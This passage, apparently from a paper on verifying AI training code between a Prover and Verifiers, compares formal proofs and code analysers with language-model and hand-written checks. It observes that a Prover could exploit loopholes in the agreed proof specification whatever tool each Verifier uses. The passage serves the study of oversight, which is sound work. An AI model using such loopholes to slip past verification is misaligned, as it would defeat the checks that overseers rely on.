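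Automatic code analysers and mathematical proofs can provide a more independent check on the faults they cover. This fits Yang's finding that the misses of hand-written rules and language models were almost uncorrelated. A proof that a training program changes the weights only through the declared optimizer would hold even if the rest of the code looked harmless to a language model. The parties would still have to agree on exactly what the proof must show, and the Prover could exploit a loophole in that rule whichever tool each Verifier used.
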